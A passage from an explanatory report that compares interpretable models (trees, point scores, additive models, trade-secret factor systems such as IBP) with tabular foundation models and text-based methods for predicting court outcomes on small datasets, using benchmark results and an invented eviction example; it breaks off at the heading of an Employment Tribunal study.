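| Tree | Leaves | Training errors | Error rate + size penalty |
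|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the landlord | 1 | 90 | 0.300 + 0.01 = 0.310 |
| Ask only about the notice | 2 | 80 | 0.267 + 0.02 = 0.287 |
| Three questions | 4 | 66 | 0.220 + 0.04 = 0.260 |
| Six questions | 7 | 60 | 0.200 + 0.07 = 0.270 |

The error counts in the last two rows are invented. GOSDT would choose the four-leaf tree, because the larger one uses three more leaves to correct only six more rulings. The program avoids building every possible tree by discarding all extensions of a partial tree when it can prove that none will beat the best tree found so far. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports that this search yields smaller trees than the greedy method, with competitive accuracy, but that models designed to be sparse take much longer to train. With 12 features and 300 rulings, the extra time is rarely a problem.

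The chosen tree is optimal only for the training rulings, so it can still overfit. GOSDT also requires yes-or-no features, so the researcher has to split an amount such as rent arrears at one or more thresholds. Each additional threshold increases the risk of fitting noise.

Both kinds of tree have fewer cases in each branch as they grow. After three questions, a leaf might contain 15 rulings, nine of them tenant wins. The tree would predict that the tenant wins, but it would predict the opposite if two of those nine rulings had gone the other way. Logistic regression, by contrast, uses all 300 rulings to estimate every weight.

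### Point scores and additive models

A point score is a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, so that anyone can add it up in their head. Dividing the penalised eviction weights by 0.6 and rounding gives 2 points for a defective notice, 1 for reported repairs and −1 for high arrears. The total corresponds to a probability:

| Points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's chance of winning | 11% | 18% | 29% | 43% | 57% |

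A tenant with a defective notice and high arrears has one point and a 29% chance, as before. A tenant with a defective notice, reported repairs and low arrears has a 57% chance instead of 62%, because rounding reduced the weight on repairs from 0.8 to the equivalent of 0.6. Some programs avoid part of this loss by searching directly for the whole-number weights that fit best.

If a feature is a quantity, such as months of arrears, a linear model assumes that every additional month changes the log-odds by the same amount. An additive model replaces the weight with a curve. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, give the general form:

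g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

For eviction rulings, E[y] is the probability that the tenant wins, g converts it into log-odds, β₀ is the starting value and each fᵢ is the curve for one feature. The curve for arrears could stay flat up to a statutory threshold and drop sharply above it. A yes-or-no feature has only two values, so a single weight describes its effect as well as a curve does. On the 12 eviction features, an additive model of this form is the same as logistic regression.

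The explainable boosting machine, developed by Microsoft Research, learns a curve for each feature in small steps. It fits a very shallow tree to the current errors using one feature, adds the result to that feature's curve, and moves on to the next feature, cycling through them all many times. It repeats this process on different subsamples of the data and averages the curves. It can then add joint effects for pairs of features. A person can plot every curve and joint effect, and the prediction is exactly their sum.

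This flexibility needs data. Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce results from InterpretML, the software package that includes the explainable boosting machine. On a large census dataset, the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.928 and logistic regression had 0.907. On a much smaller heart disease dataset, they had 0.898 and 0.895, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. On the same heart disease data, a random forest scored 0.890 and XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, scored 0.851. When Liyanage and Thayasivam trained the explainable boosting machine on these data themselves, its AUC was 0.887, and 0.886 after they tuned its settings. The datasets differ in more than size, so this only suggests that curves help little when there are few cases.

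These models differ most in how they handle interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose a court has to dismiss any claim based on a defective notice, however much the tenant owes. The logistic regression above cannot represent this rule. Even when the notice is defective, high arrears lower its estimate of the tenant's chance from 43% to 29%, and the point score has the same problem. A tree can represent the rule by splitting on arrears only when the notice is valid.

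A researcher can correct the linear model by adding a feature for "defective notice and high arrears" with a weight of 0.6, which cancels the effect of arrears. But 12 features form 66 pairs, and adding them all would leave 78 weights to learn from 90 tenant wins. An explainable boosting machine searches for the important pairs, though with so few cases it can easily choose pairs that only appear to matter by chance. Someone who knows the law can name the two or three pairs worth including.

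Decision trees, by contrast, are inefficient at adding up many small, independent effects. With ten such features, a linear model needs only ten weights, while a tree has to repeat the later questions in every branch and could need 1,024 leaves.

Another way to handle missing interactions is to put a neural network in front of the linear model. Sivaranjani and Jayabharathy (2025) did this in *Legal Logit Model for predicting judicial disagreement in Indian courts* to predict when India's Supreme Court would reverse a lower court, arguing that ordinary logit models miss complex interactions. Their combined model reached 80% accuracy, more than the logit and neural models they compared it with. However, the Court reversed in only 928 of about 8,000 appeals. If the test cases had the same mix, always predicting affirmance would have scored 88%. The features also came from the finished judgments.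 Sivaranjani and Jayabharathy describe the model as interpretable, but a person cannot easily follow the neural layers that come before its readable final layer.

No interpretable model is a safe default. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared seven interpretable models, including logistic regression, greedy trees, GOSDT and explainable boosting machines, on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and found no stable ranking. Dataset characteristics such as the number of cases or the balance of outcomes did not reliably predict which model would do best, so a researcher has to try several and treat the choice among them as part of training.

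### Models built on legal factors

All the models so far have to learn from the rulings whether a feature helps the tenant or the landlord, although a lawyer could supply this information. Research on American trade-secret law shows how to build such knowledge into a model. In trade-secret disputes, the plaintiff accuses a competitor of wrongfully using confidential product information.

*Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes HYPO, the first program of this kind, which was designed to argue by comparing cases. HYPO describes a case by dimensions, such as how widely the plaintiff disclosed a trade secret. Each dimension ranges from favouring the plaintiff to favouring the defendant. HYPO ranks precedents by how much they have in common with the new case and uses the closest ones to argue for each side.

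A later program, CATO, taught law students to make such arguments and replaced dimensions with 26 yes-or-no factors, 13 for each side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) defines a factor as a stereotypical fact pattern that favours one side, though other facts may outweigh it. Every factor has a legal rationale. For example, *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) lists disclosing product information in negotiations as a factor that favours the defendant, because the plaintiff gave the property away.

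Factors are easier to compare than dimensions but discard matters of degree. Chorley and Bench-Capon explain that CATO has one factor for disclosing the secret to outsiders and a separate, stronger one for disclosing it in a public forum. A plaintiff who told two suppliers and one who told two hundred have the same factor. *HYPO'S Legacy* (Bench-Capon, 2017) points out that the person coding the cases now decides where a dimension stops favouring the plaintiff, which the lawyers might have wanted to argue about.

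A single precedent is much more informative if each factor always favours the same side. In *Dynamics Research Corp. v. Analytic Sciences Corp.*, decided in 1980, three factors favoured the plaintiff: a unique product, security measures and a nondisclosure agreement. Two favoured the defendant: the agreement did not specify which information was confidential, and the plaintiff had disclosed its information in a public forum. The defendant won, so a defendant should also win any case with at least those two defendant factors and no plaintiff factors beyond those three. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*. It extends the precedent to 16,384 combinations of factors, whereas a regression would treat the case as one row of data.

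There are 67 million possible combinations, though, so *Dynamics* covers only one in 4,096. With fewer than 200 precedents, most combinations remain open. Precedents can also contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example with two factors for each side:

| Case | Plaintiff factors | Defendant factors | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security measures | Reverse engineering, disclosure | Plaintiff |
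| 2 | Security measures, deception | Reverse engineering | Defendant |
| 3 | Security measures, deception | Reverse engineering, disclosure | Unknown |

Case 3 is stronger for the plaintiff than Case 1, which the plaintiff won, but it is also stronger for the defendant than Case 2, which the defendant won. The precedents therefore support opposite outcomes, and the factors alone cannot determine which to follow. A lawyer would ask which court decided each precedent and when, but the factors do not include this information.

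Issue-Based Prediction, or IBP, was designed to forecast outcomes despite such conflicts. Brüninghaus and Ashley (2003), in *Combining Case-Based and Model-Based Reasoning for Predicting the Outcome of Legal Cases*, added a legal rule that divides a dispute into issues. The plaintiff has to show that the information was valuable and that it took steps to keep it secret. It also has to show that the defendant either obtained the information by improper means or used it in breach of a confidential relationship. IBP assigns factors to these issues and predicts each issue separately:

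1. If all the factors on an issue favour one side, that side wins the issue.
2. If they conflict, IBP looks for precedents that share all of them. If the same side won every such precedent, it wins the issue.
3. If the precedents disagree, IBP backs the side that won most of them and tries to explain the exceptions. It can dismiss an exception if a "knockout factor", one strong enough to decide a case almost alone, accounts for the result. If an exception remains, IBP abstains.
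4. If no precedent shares all the factors, IBP broadens the search.

The legal rule then combines the issues into a forecast. Grabmair's (2016) dissertation, *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes*, records IBP's forecast for *Dynamics*. On the confidential relationship, IBP used only the nondisclosure agreement, which favoured the plaintiff. On secrecy, it found four precedents with the same mix of factors, all won by the defendant. On the value of the information, it found one, also won by the defendant. IBP correctly predicted that the defendant would win.

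A person can check each of these steps and see a weakness, which is that IBP uses the winner of the whole case as evidence about a single issue. In three of the four precedents on secrecy, competitors already knew the information, which may be why the defendant won. In *Computer Models for Legal Prediction*, Ashley and Bruninghaus (2006) value IBP partly because it shows users the counterexamples to its forecast, but they still consider such forecasts too risky for estimating what a case should settle for.

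### The trade-secret experiments

The original evaluation of IBP used the 148 cases coded for CATO and a few dozen more. Published totals range from 184 to 186 cases. In the results that *HYPO'S Legacy* reproduces, IBP forecast 170 of 186 cases correctly, made 15 errors and abstained once. A program that learns if-then rules from the data scored about 88%. Naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each factor as if the factors were independent, scored 86.5%. HYPO abstained in 50 cases and forecast 127 of the other 136 correctly.

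Grabmair later tested a rebuilt version of IBP on a harder set of cases. Many of the original cases have factors for only one side and are easy to forecast, so he kept only the 121 with at least one factor for each side. Plaintiffs had won 74 of these and defendants 47. He tested every method with five-fold cross-validation and with leave-one-out testing, which trains on 120 cases, forecasts the remaining one and repeats this for every case.

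| Method | Original evaluation, 186 cases | 121 contested cases, leave-one-out | 121 contested cases, five-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.4% | 81.0% | 72.5% |
| IBP without knockout factors | – | 58.7% | 56.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 86.5% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Greedy decision tree | – | 77.7% | 83.5% |
| Always predict the plaintiff | – | 61.2% | 61.2% |

On the contested cases, IBP no longer beat naive Bayes. In leave-one-out testing, IBP got 98 cases right and naive Bayes got 102, a difference too small to show that naive Bayes is better. In five-fold testing, IBP had about 24 fewer precedents to search and lost 8.5 points, while naive Bayes lost none. A model that needs to find matching precedents can therefore do much worse when it has fewer cases, even with expert knowledge built in.

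The knockout factors may have inflated IBP's test score. Without them, IBP scored below the baseline, although part of that drop probably came from abstentions rather than wrong forecasts. *HYPO'S Legacy* reports that IBP's developers defined a knockout factor partly by how often the side it favored won when it was present. If they calculated those rates from the test cases, the outcomes of those cases had already influenced the model.

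Grabmair also could not reproduce the original result. His version scored 85.4% on 185 cases, and the available documentation did not show exactly which factors the developers had assigned to which issues. When he used his own assignment, which also included a factor that IBP had ignored, accuracy fell to 79%. Experts could reasonably make these assignments differently, so counting a factor model's weights leaves out some of its adjustable parts.

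Grabmair's own system, VJAP, assigns weights to how factors affect four legal values, such as fair competition and the plaintiff's interest in its property. It then builds arguments from precedents and predicts a winner from their combined strength. When VJAP could cite only earlier cases, its accuracy was 84.3% in leave-one-out testing, the same as naive Bayes, and 82.1% in five-fold testing, slightly below naive Bayes. It has 55 weights, more than one for each defendant win, yet in leave-one-out testing it was only about one percentage point more accurate on its training cases than on the test cases. Fixing in advance which side each factor helps and the short search for weights probably both limited overfitting. Grabmair ran no significance tests, because the collection was small and earlier researchers had picked the cases by hand. He had also used nine of the test cases to develop the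 system.

These experiments do not show how a black-box model would have performed, because Grabmair included no random forest or neural network and every model in the table is interpretable. *HYPO'S Legacy* mentions a neural network that scored above 98%, but on 1,500 artificially generated cases. Later factor programs were tested on only 32 trade-secret cases, because most of the original case analyses were never released. They scored between 78% and 97%, and a single case changes a score by about three percentage points.

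Factor models also fail when the list of factors leaves out a relevant fact. Chorley and Bench-Capon describe *Mineral Deposits v. Zigan*, which most versions of their program got wrong. The defendant had reverse-engineered the product, which normally helps the defence. But the plaintiff had lent it the product in confidence, and no factor in the program's description of the case recorded that. Someone had to read the judgment and add the missing fact, since more precedents coded in the same way would not have helped.

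Coding factors takes legal skill even when the list is complete. CATO, for example, has one factor for information that someone could obtain by reverse engineering and another for information that the defendant did obtain that way. Ashley and Bruninghaus (2009), in *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes*, connected IBP to SMILE, a program that tries to identify the factors from a written description of the facts. *HYPO'S Legacy* puts the combined system's accuracy closer to 70%, so most of IBP's advantage disappeared without human coders. SMILE predates the language models that now do part of this coding.

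## Comparing accuracy on tables of case features

The argument for interpretable models starts with the claim that they predict about as well as black boxes when cases are few. A single small dataset cannot test this, because good models often differ by only 0.01 or 0.02 in AUC. An AUC of 0.80 measured on all 300 invented eviction rulings would have a 95% interval of about 0.74 to 0.86. Researchers therefore compare models on many small tables, or on tables with enough cases to measure a small gap. Most of these tables come from medicine, credit and other fields outside the law.

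### Forty-four small tables

*Squeezing Lemons with Hammers* (Knauer and Rodner, 2024) compared logistic regression with four black boxes on 44 tables, each with a yes-or-no outcome. The tables had between 32 and 500 rows, with a median of 204. The logistic regression penalized squared weights, and cross-validation chose the strength of the penalty from just four values. Two of the black boxes, AutoPrognosis and AutoGluon, are automated machine learning programs that fit several kinds of model and combine them. The other two, TabPFN and HyperFast, are neural networks pretrained on other tables.

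Logistic regression did at least as well as the best of the four on 16% of the tables. Its AUC was within 1% of the best on 34% of them and within 3% on 55%. The same researchers repeated these figures in *PMLBmini* (Knauer, Grimm and Rodner, 2024), when they released the tables as a benchmark.

The best black box led by more than 3% on the other 45% of the tables, although the 55% is usually cited as evidence for parity. That lead comes partly from choosing the best black box by its test scores, since the highest of four noisy scores tends to be too high. Someone with one table has to pick a black box before seeing how it does on new cases. Across all 44 tables, AutoPrognosis and TabPFN ranked significantly higher than logistic regression, while AutoGluon and HyperFast did not. TabPFN's result is probably too good, because its developers had used 45% of the 44 tables when they designed its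 training data. When Knauer and colleagues left those tables out, they found no significant differences between any of the methods, though a real difference could easily go undetected with only two dozen tables.

The automated programs tended to win on tables where similar cases often had opposite outcomes, so that no simple boundary separated the two groups. The pretrained networks' lead depended more on how the feature values were distributed. Knauer and colleagues suggest that these networks do best on tables that resemble their pretraining data. Both findings are tentative because the researchers calculated 3,932 properties of each table and looked for the best predictors of a black box's lead. Even if none of the properties mattered, about 197 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

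The number of rows was barely correlated with the black boxes' lead (−0.09 to 0.08), so having fewer cases did not favour logistic regression at these dataset sizes. The number of events per feature had a somewhat stronger correlation (−0.20 to −0.36). The lead tended to be larger when there were fewer events per feature, the opposite of what the usual warning about overfitting would suggest. One possible reason is that a linear model with too many weights overfits too, and a penalty only partly prevents it. Knauer and Rodner did not limit the number of features, so some of their logistic regressions would be too long for a person to take in.

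They advise starting with logistic regression and moving to a more complex method only if the result is not good enough. This is sensible because the simple model takes little effort to fit. But the advice covers only the order in which to try models, not how much accuracy someone gives up by stopping at logistic regression.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cannot answer that question because it included no black-box models. Its tables also come from the same collection as the 44, so the two sets of results are not independent. It found no stable ranking among interpretable models for yes-or-no outcomes, although explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and only naive Bayes was clearly worse than the rest. The differences were much larger on 137 tables where the outcome was a quantity. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula,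 did best on those tables, and linear models were near the bottom. The choice of interpretable model may therefore matter more when predicting the size of an alimony award than when predicting whether the court will make one.

### Predicting reoffending

The most studied legal table comes from Broward County, Florida. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published the COMPAS scores of defendants there, along with their criminal records and whether they were rearrested within two years. The score's secrecy was already controversial, and that year the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on a challenge to it by a defendant, Eric Loomis.

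Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, used 7,214 of these defendants to test how much complexity the prediction needs. They repeatedly trained models on 80% of the defendants and tested them on the rest:

| Model | Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Age and number of prior convictions | 66.8% |
| Logistic regression | Seven | 66.6% |
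| Non-linear support vector machine, a black box | Seven | 65.2% |
| COMPAS | Secret formula | 65.4% |

The two-feature model did as well as COMPAS, whose AUC was about 0.70, but none of the models was good. About 45% of the defendants were rearrested, so always predicting no rearrest would have been right 55% of the time. That baseline is too low because the table included too many reoffenders. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had required two years of follow-up for people who were not rearrested but not for those who were. With the same rule for everyone, the rearrest rate is about 36%, and always predicting no rearrest is right 64% of the time. Correcting the data would also change the models' scores, so the two-feature model's 66.8% accuracy is not directly comparable with 64%, but the models' advantage over the baseline is probably much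 smaller than it first appeared.

Interpretable and black-box models may therefore be equally accurate on the Broward data only because the features contain little more for any model to learn. Simple models also tend to do relatively well when outcomes depend heavily on chance.

Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2017) used a much larger sample in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, 33,796 prisoners released in 15 American states in 1994. They predicted six outcomes, from any new arrest to specific types of violent crime. Their interpretable model, a point score built by a program called SLIM, was about as accurate as random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. Ordinary greedy trees did not do as well, because the researchers could not find settings that made them both accurate and short enough to read. A comparison that used only those trees as its interpretable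 models would have underestimated how accurate an interpretable model could be on this dataset.

In *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2022) compared interpretable and black-box models using data on about 2,000 people from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky. Several interpretable models, including point scores and explainable boosting machines, predicted new crimes as well as the black boxes. They were also more accurate than COMPAS and the Arnold Public Safety Assessment, a published point score that many American courts use before trial. But models trained in one place did not transfer well to the other, and the researchers recommended training them separately for each location and updating them over time. A court with few cases therefore cannot assume that adding another state's records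 will make up for the shortage.

These studies support parity more directly than the 44 general tables do, because they concern people in the justice system. But most of their samples are large, and Rudin is an author of both larger studies. None of the studies tested the pretrained tabular models that are now the strongest competitors.

### How a tabular foundation model learns

A random forest or an ordinary neural network has to learn everything from the 300 eviction rulings. A tabular foundation model starts with information from other tables. TabPFN, made by the company Prior Labs, is the best-known example. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, explain that its developers pretrain it once, on millions of synthetic tables. The Prior Labs Team (2026), in *TabPFN-3*, describe how they make these tables for the current generation:

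1. A program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, with arrows from each cause to what it influences.
2. It fills in values by starting with random numbers and passing them along the arrows through random functions, adding noise on the way.
3. It picks some of the quantities as features and another as the outcome, which gives a complete table.

During pretraining, the network sees the outcomes for some rows of a table and has to predict them for the others. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the loss as small as possible. The Neuralk-AI Research Team (2026), in *Seldon TFM family*, give the loss for models of this kind:

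loss = average of −ln q(y | x, D)

Here D is the set of rows with known outcomes, x is the features of another row, y is that row's true outcome, and q is the probability the network gives to y. The average is over all the synthetic tables, so the network learns a general method for predicting outcomes from a small table.

The ideal version of that method is Bayesian. It considers every process that could have produced the table, weights each by how well it explains the known rows, and averages their predictions:

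p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

Each φ is one possible process. Suppose there were only two, equally likely at the start. Under one, tenants with a defective notice win 80% of the time, and under the other, 40%. In the table, four of the five such tenants won. This result is about five times as likely under the first process, which now has a probability of 84%. The prediction for the next tenant is 0.84 × 80% + 0.16 × 40%, or about 74%. The raw share of wins was 80%, so the prior has pulled the estimate towards the middle, much as a penalty does in logistic regression. In practice, there are too many processes to calculate this average, so the network learns to approximate it.

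To use the model, a researcher gives it the 300 rulings together with the new case. It returns a probability in one pass, and its internal numbers do not change. In TabPFN-3, the last step of this calculation is a weighted average of the known outcomes:

p = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + α₃₀₀y₃₀₀

Each y is 1 if the tenant won that ruling and 0 otherwise. The weights α add up to 1 and are larger for rulings that the network treats as more similar to the new case. If the rulings that tenants won have a combined weight of 0.6, the prediction is 60%. Weighting past rulings is a little like citing precedents, but nobody can follow how the network's 53 million internal numbers produced the weights. The model also averages several such passes over differently prepared versions of the table. Anyone can download the model, but its complexity makes it a black box.

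Pretraining weakens the argument for using simple models when data are scarce. Logistic regression has low variance because its form rules out most patterns in advance. A tabular foundation model can also give low probability to implausible patterns, but it can still fit a complicated one when the data support it. *TabPFN* (2025), an explanation of the model for statisticians, reports that it sometimes predicted better than the lasso even on data that met the lasso's assumptions.

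However, the synthetic tables contain many patterns of cause and effect but no law, such as the rule that a defective notice can defeat a landlord's claim. According to *Seldon TFM family*, such a model works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles the synthetic ones. Some logical rules are a weak point. In one of the Neuralk-AI team's tests, the outcome depended on whether an odd or even number of eight yes-or-no features were present, with 5% of the outcomes reversed. The best possible accuracy was 95.4%. Three of the ten models reached it, including the team's own two, but Kumo-Tabular, one of the most accurate models on general benchmarks, scored only 67.4%. Few legal rules combine eight features in this way, but the rule that short and long tenancies need different forms has the same structure with two features, the length of the tenancy and the form used.

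Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, found a similar weakness. They replaced half of the main layers in eight of these models with a simple linear calculation, and the median loss of AUC across 171 datasets was at most 0.002. This suggests that most tables do not need so many layers. When they kept only one layer, the largest average loss, 0.128, was on a table whose outcome follows a logical rule. Removing layers makes the models faster, but their calculations are still far too long to read.

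### How accurate these models are now

The main public comparison is TabArena. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, started it with 51 datasets that they had chosen by hand from 1,053. It ranks models by Elo rating, a system best known from chess, in which every model plays every other on each dataset and the more accurate one wins. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

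1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition. On 16 November 2026, the three highest-ranked entries for classification were LimiX-2, Kumo-Tabular and Seldon, all tabular foundation models. Their ratings over all 51 datasets, including some where the outcome is a quantity, were 1,998, 1,971 and 1,904. *Seldon TFM family*, written by Seldon's developers, reports these figures from the official leaderboard. A model rated 1,998 should beat the default random forest in 99.7% of comparisons.

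An Elo rating measures how often a model wins, not by how much. A model that was always ahead by 0.001 of AUC would have a very high rating but almost no practical advantage. TabArena also excludes datasets with fewer than 500 training rows and datasets that are unsuitable for a random split into training and test cases. It would therefore exclude the 300 eviction rulings, as well as a dataset that spans a change in the law.

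A comparison on loans gives the size of the advantage. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 methods on 14 datasets in which the outcome was whether a borrower defaulted. TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.764. The best conventional method was CatBoost, a program for boosted trees, with 0.750. The researchers then cut nine of the larger datasets down to smaller samples, and in a separate experiment removed defaults from six of them to make the outcome rarer:

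| Data | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 loans | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 30,000 loans | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.754 | – |
| 15% of borrowers default | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.718 | 0.715 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost in AUC was 0.023 with 750 loans and 0.009 with 30,000, and it grew as defaults became rarer. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that scarce data favours a simple model, because the black box gained most where data were scarcest. With 750 loans, its lead over logistic regression was 0.027. Given a random defaulter and a random non-defaulter, TabPFN-3 would rank the pair correctly about 70 times in 100, and logistic regression about 67 times.

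The value of three extra pairs in 100 depends on the use, and the figure is uncertain. Baesens and colleagues drew only one sample of each size from each dataset, and they describe the results for the smallest samples as noisy. They also note that a small sample from a large loan portfolio may differ from a portfolio that was always small. Likewise, a tribunal that hears 300 cases a year may record them differently from one that hears 30,000.

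The gap was much wider when the outcome was the share of a loan that the lender lost. With only 130 loans, TabPFN-3 explained 45% of the variation in losses, CatBoost 33% and linear regression 17%. One of the four datasets in this experiment had 52 features, far too many for an ordinary linear regression on 130 rows, so a stronger penalty or a shorter list of features might have narrowed the gap. Even so, someone predicting damages or maintenance payments from a small table has good reason to try a foundation model.

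TabPFN-3 was worse than logistic regression at predicting the average default rate. It underestimated the rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by 0.08 points. Logistic regression has a built-in advantage here, because fitting its intercept without a penalty makes the average prediction equal the actual rate in the training cases. The error matters to a lawyer who multiplies the probability by the value of a claim to decide on a settlement, but not to one who only wants to rank claims from weak to strong. Researchers can correct the predictions afterwards, but that takes additional cases.

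The credit results also show that evidence for parity can go out of date quickly. Knauer and Rodner tested the original TabPFN, which was among the weakest methods on the loan data, partly because its developers designed it for at most about 1,000 rows and most of the loan datasets are much larger. The 55% figure therefore applies to logistic regression against the black boxes of early 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models.

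### Tests on very small tables

Other researchers have tested newer models with very few cases, though not on those 44 tables. *TabICLv2* (2026), which introduced the model of the same name, describes a test that gave each model only 16 labelled rows from each of 220 datasets, 101 of which had a yes-or-no outcome. Each model then predicted up to 1,984 other rows, so the scores were far more precise than a small dataset would normally allow. TabICLv2 came second to another foundation model and ahead of every conventional method, although it had been pretrained only on tables with at least 300 training rows.

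TabBench-Bio, a benchmark of biomedical tables, allows at most 100 training rows but up to 10,000 features. According to *Seldon TFM family*, foundation models filled the top places there too in November 2026. The leader, Kumo-Tabular, had a rating of 1,240, which corresponds to beating the default random forest about 80% of the time. That lead is much smaller than the one on TabArena. Chance probably decides more of the comparisons with so few training rows, and tables of gene measurements differ from TabArena's in many other ways, as well as from a lawyer's table of 12 yes-or-no features.

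The most dramatic result on a small table is the least convincing. On 303 heart patients, Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 84% for logistic regression, 91% for a random forest, 96% for TabPFN, and 99% for a version of TabPFN with extra training on the same data. But they also report drawing samples of 500 from each dataset, which is possible with 303 patients only if some appear more than once. If copies of the same patient were in both the training and test data, a model that compares new rows with known ones would have an unfair advantage.

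Another of their datasets, called "Law", covers law students, not court cases. With 500 training rows, TabPFN and logistic regression each predicted about 90% of the outcomes correctly. The outcomes are very unbalanced, so always predicting the most common one might have scored nearly as well.

### A large study that found parity

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful recent case for an interpretable model. The researchers used 442,067 responses to an American health survey to predict whether a person had ever had a heart attack. Ten models, including two tabular foundation models, at first had AUCs of about 0.89. The researchers then removed two features that gave away the answer, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan. Every model's AUC fell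 by about 0.05, to between 0.8395 and 0.8440.

| Model | AUC without the two features |
|---|---|
| TabICL, a tabular foundation model | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost | 0.8439 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8430 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |
| TabPFN v2, an older version | 0.8395 |

Before the study, the researchers decided to accept a loss of up to 0.005 in AUC. They showed that the explainable boosting machine was within this margin of every other model, but doing so took far more data than any small legal dataset contains. With 300 rulings, the uncertainty in a single AUC is more than ten times the margin.

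The sample size also limits how far the result applies to small datasets. Each model trained on data from about 265,000 people, although TabPFN v2 could use only 10,000 at a time. With that many cases, a model can learn the pattern from the data alone, so pretraining adds little. In the loan experiments, the advantage of foundation models also shrank as the samples grew. The survey result is therefore consistent with the advantage they had with 750 loans, and neither of the two foundation models tested on the survey is current. The explainable boosting machine, with 37 features, is also harder to understand than a four-leaf tree.

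The effect of the two removed features may be the more useful finding for legal data. Including them changed the AUC about ten times as much as switching between the best and worst models. A coder who takes one feature of an eviction case from the judge's reasons could distort the results more than any choice between a tree and a neural network.

### The missing legal test

No published study appears to have tested a current tabular foundation model on coded court decisions or on reoffending. The evidence that these models are more accurate on small tables comes from loan data, patient data and general collections of datasets. The evidence that interpretable models match black-box models in the justice system comes from studies that did not include tabular foundation models. Court data could favour either kind of model. Features that lawyers have chosen and coded carefully may leave few further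 patterns for a complex model to detect, but legal rules often make one fact matter only in combination with another, and a plain linear model misses such interactions.

The Broward County table would allow a direct test. A researcher could correct the follow-up error, then draw 300 defendants at random and train a point score, a small tree, a logistic regression and a current foundation model on them. All four could be tested on the remaining defendants, about 6,000 people, which would leave each AUC uncertain by only about 0.01 either way. Repeating the draw many times would show how often each model has the highest AUC when trained on 300 cases, and by how much.

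## Comparing accuracy on the text of judgments

In every table compared so far, someone had already decided which facts of a case to record. A model can instead take the text of the judgment as its input, which avoids coding the facts by hand and may keep some that a coder would have left out. But the text has to be converted into numbers first, and the simplest way of doing this produces thousands of features for a few hundred cases.

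### From words to features

The usual method counts words and gives more importance to the rarer ones. Bertalan and Ruiz (2022), in *Using attention methods to predict judicial outcomes*, set out the standard formula, called TF-IDF:

value of a term in a ruling = (number of times it appears there) × log(N / n)

Here N is the number of rulings and n is the number that contain the term. In the 300 invented eviction rulings, "landlord" appears in every one, so its value is always 0. If "defective" appears in 30 rulings, and three times in one of them, its value in that ruling is 3 × ln(10), or 6.9.

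A linear model then learns a weight for each term. With a vocabulary of 5,000 terms and 90 tenant wins, it has about 56 features per win, whereas the coded table had 7.5 wins per feature. Some terms, perhaps a street name or a lawyer's surname, will by chance appear only in rulings that tenants won. A penalty on the weights reduces the effect of these terms, but it also reduces the effect of rare terms that are legally important.

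Word counts also discard some of the text's meaning. "The tenant owed the landlord money" and "the landlord owed the tenant money" have identical counts, and "arrears" and "unpaid rent" are unrelated features. Counting phrases of two or three words recovers some word order, but each phrase appears in fewer rulings than its individual words do.

A linear model with 5,000 weights is only partly interpretable. A reader can look up the weight of any phrase, and the forecast for a short text adds up the weights of only the phrases it contains. But 5,000 weights are too many to take in at once, unlike the rules of a four-leaf tree.

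Language models have already learned how words relate from other texts. Researchers can fine-tune them to predict outcomes by continuing the training on labelled rulings, which adjusts the model's internal numbers. They usually use models of the BERT family, which often have around a hundred million of these numbers, and the result can vary with the random seed. Many of these models accept only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, which is much shorter than most judgments. Another method, which takes less computation, uses an unchanged language model to convert each text into a few hundred numbers, called an embedding. Anyone can look up the weights of a linear model trained on embeddings, but a person can't interpret the numbers those weights multiply.

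A large language model can also predict from instructions alone (zero-shot prompting) or from instructions and a few solved cases (few-shot prompting). Because it needs no training on the dataset, a shortage of cases makes it harder to test but no less accurate. This is a serious advantage over any model that has to learn from 300 rulings.

### The Employment Tribunal study

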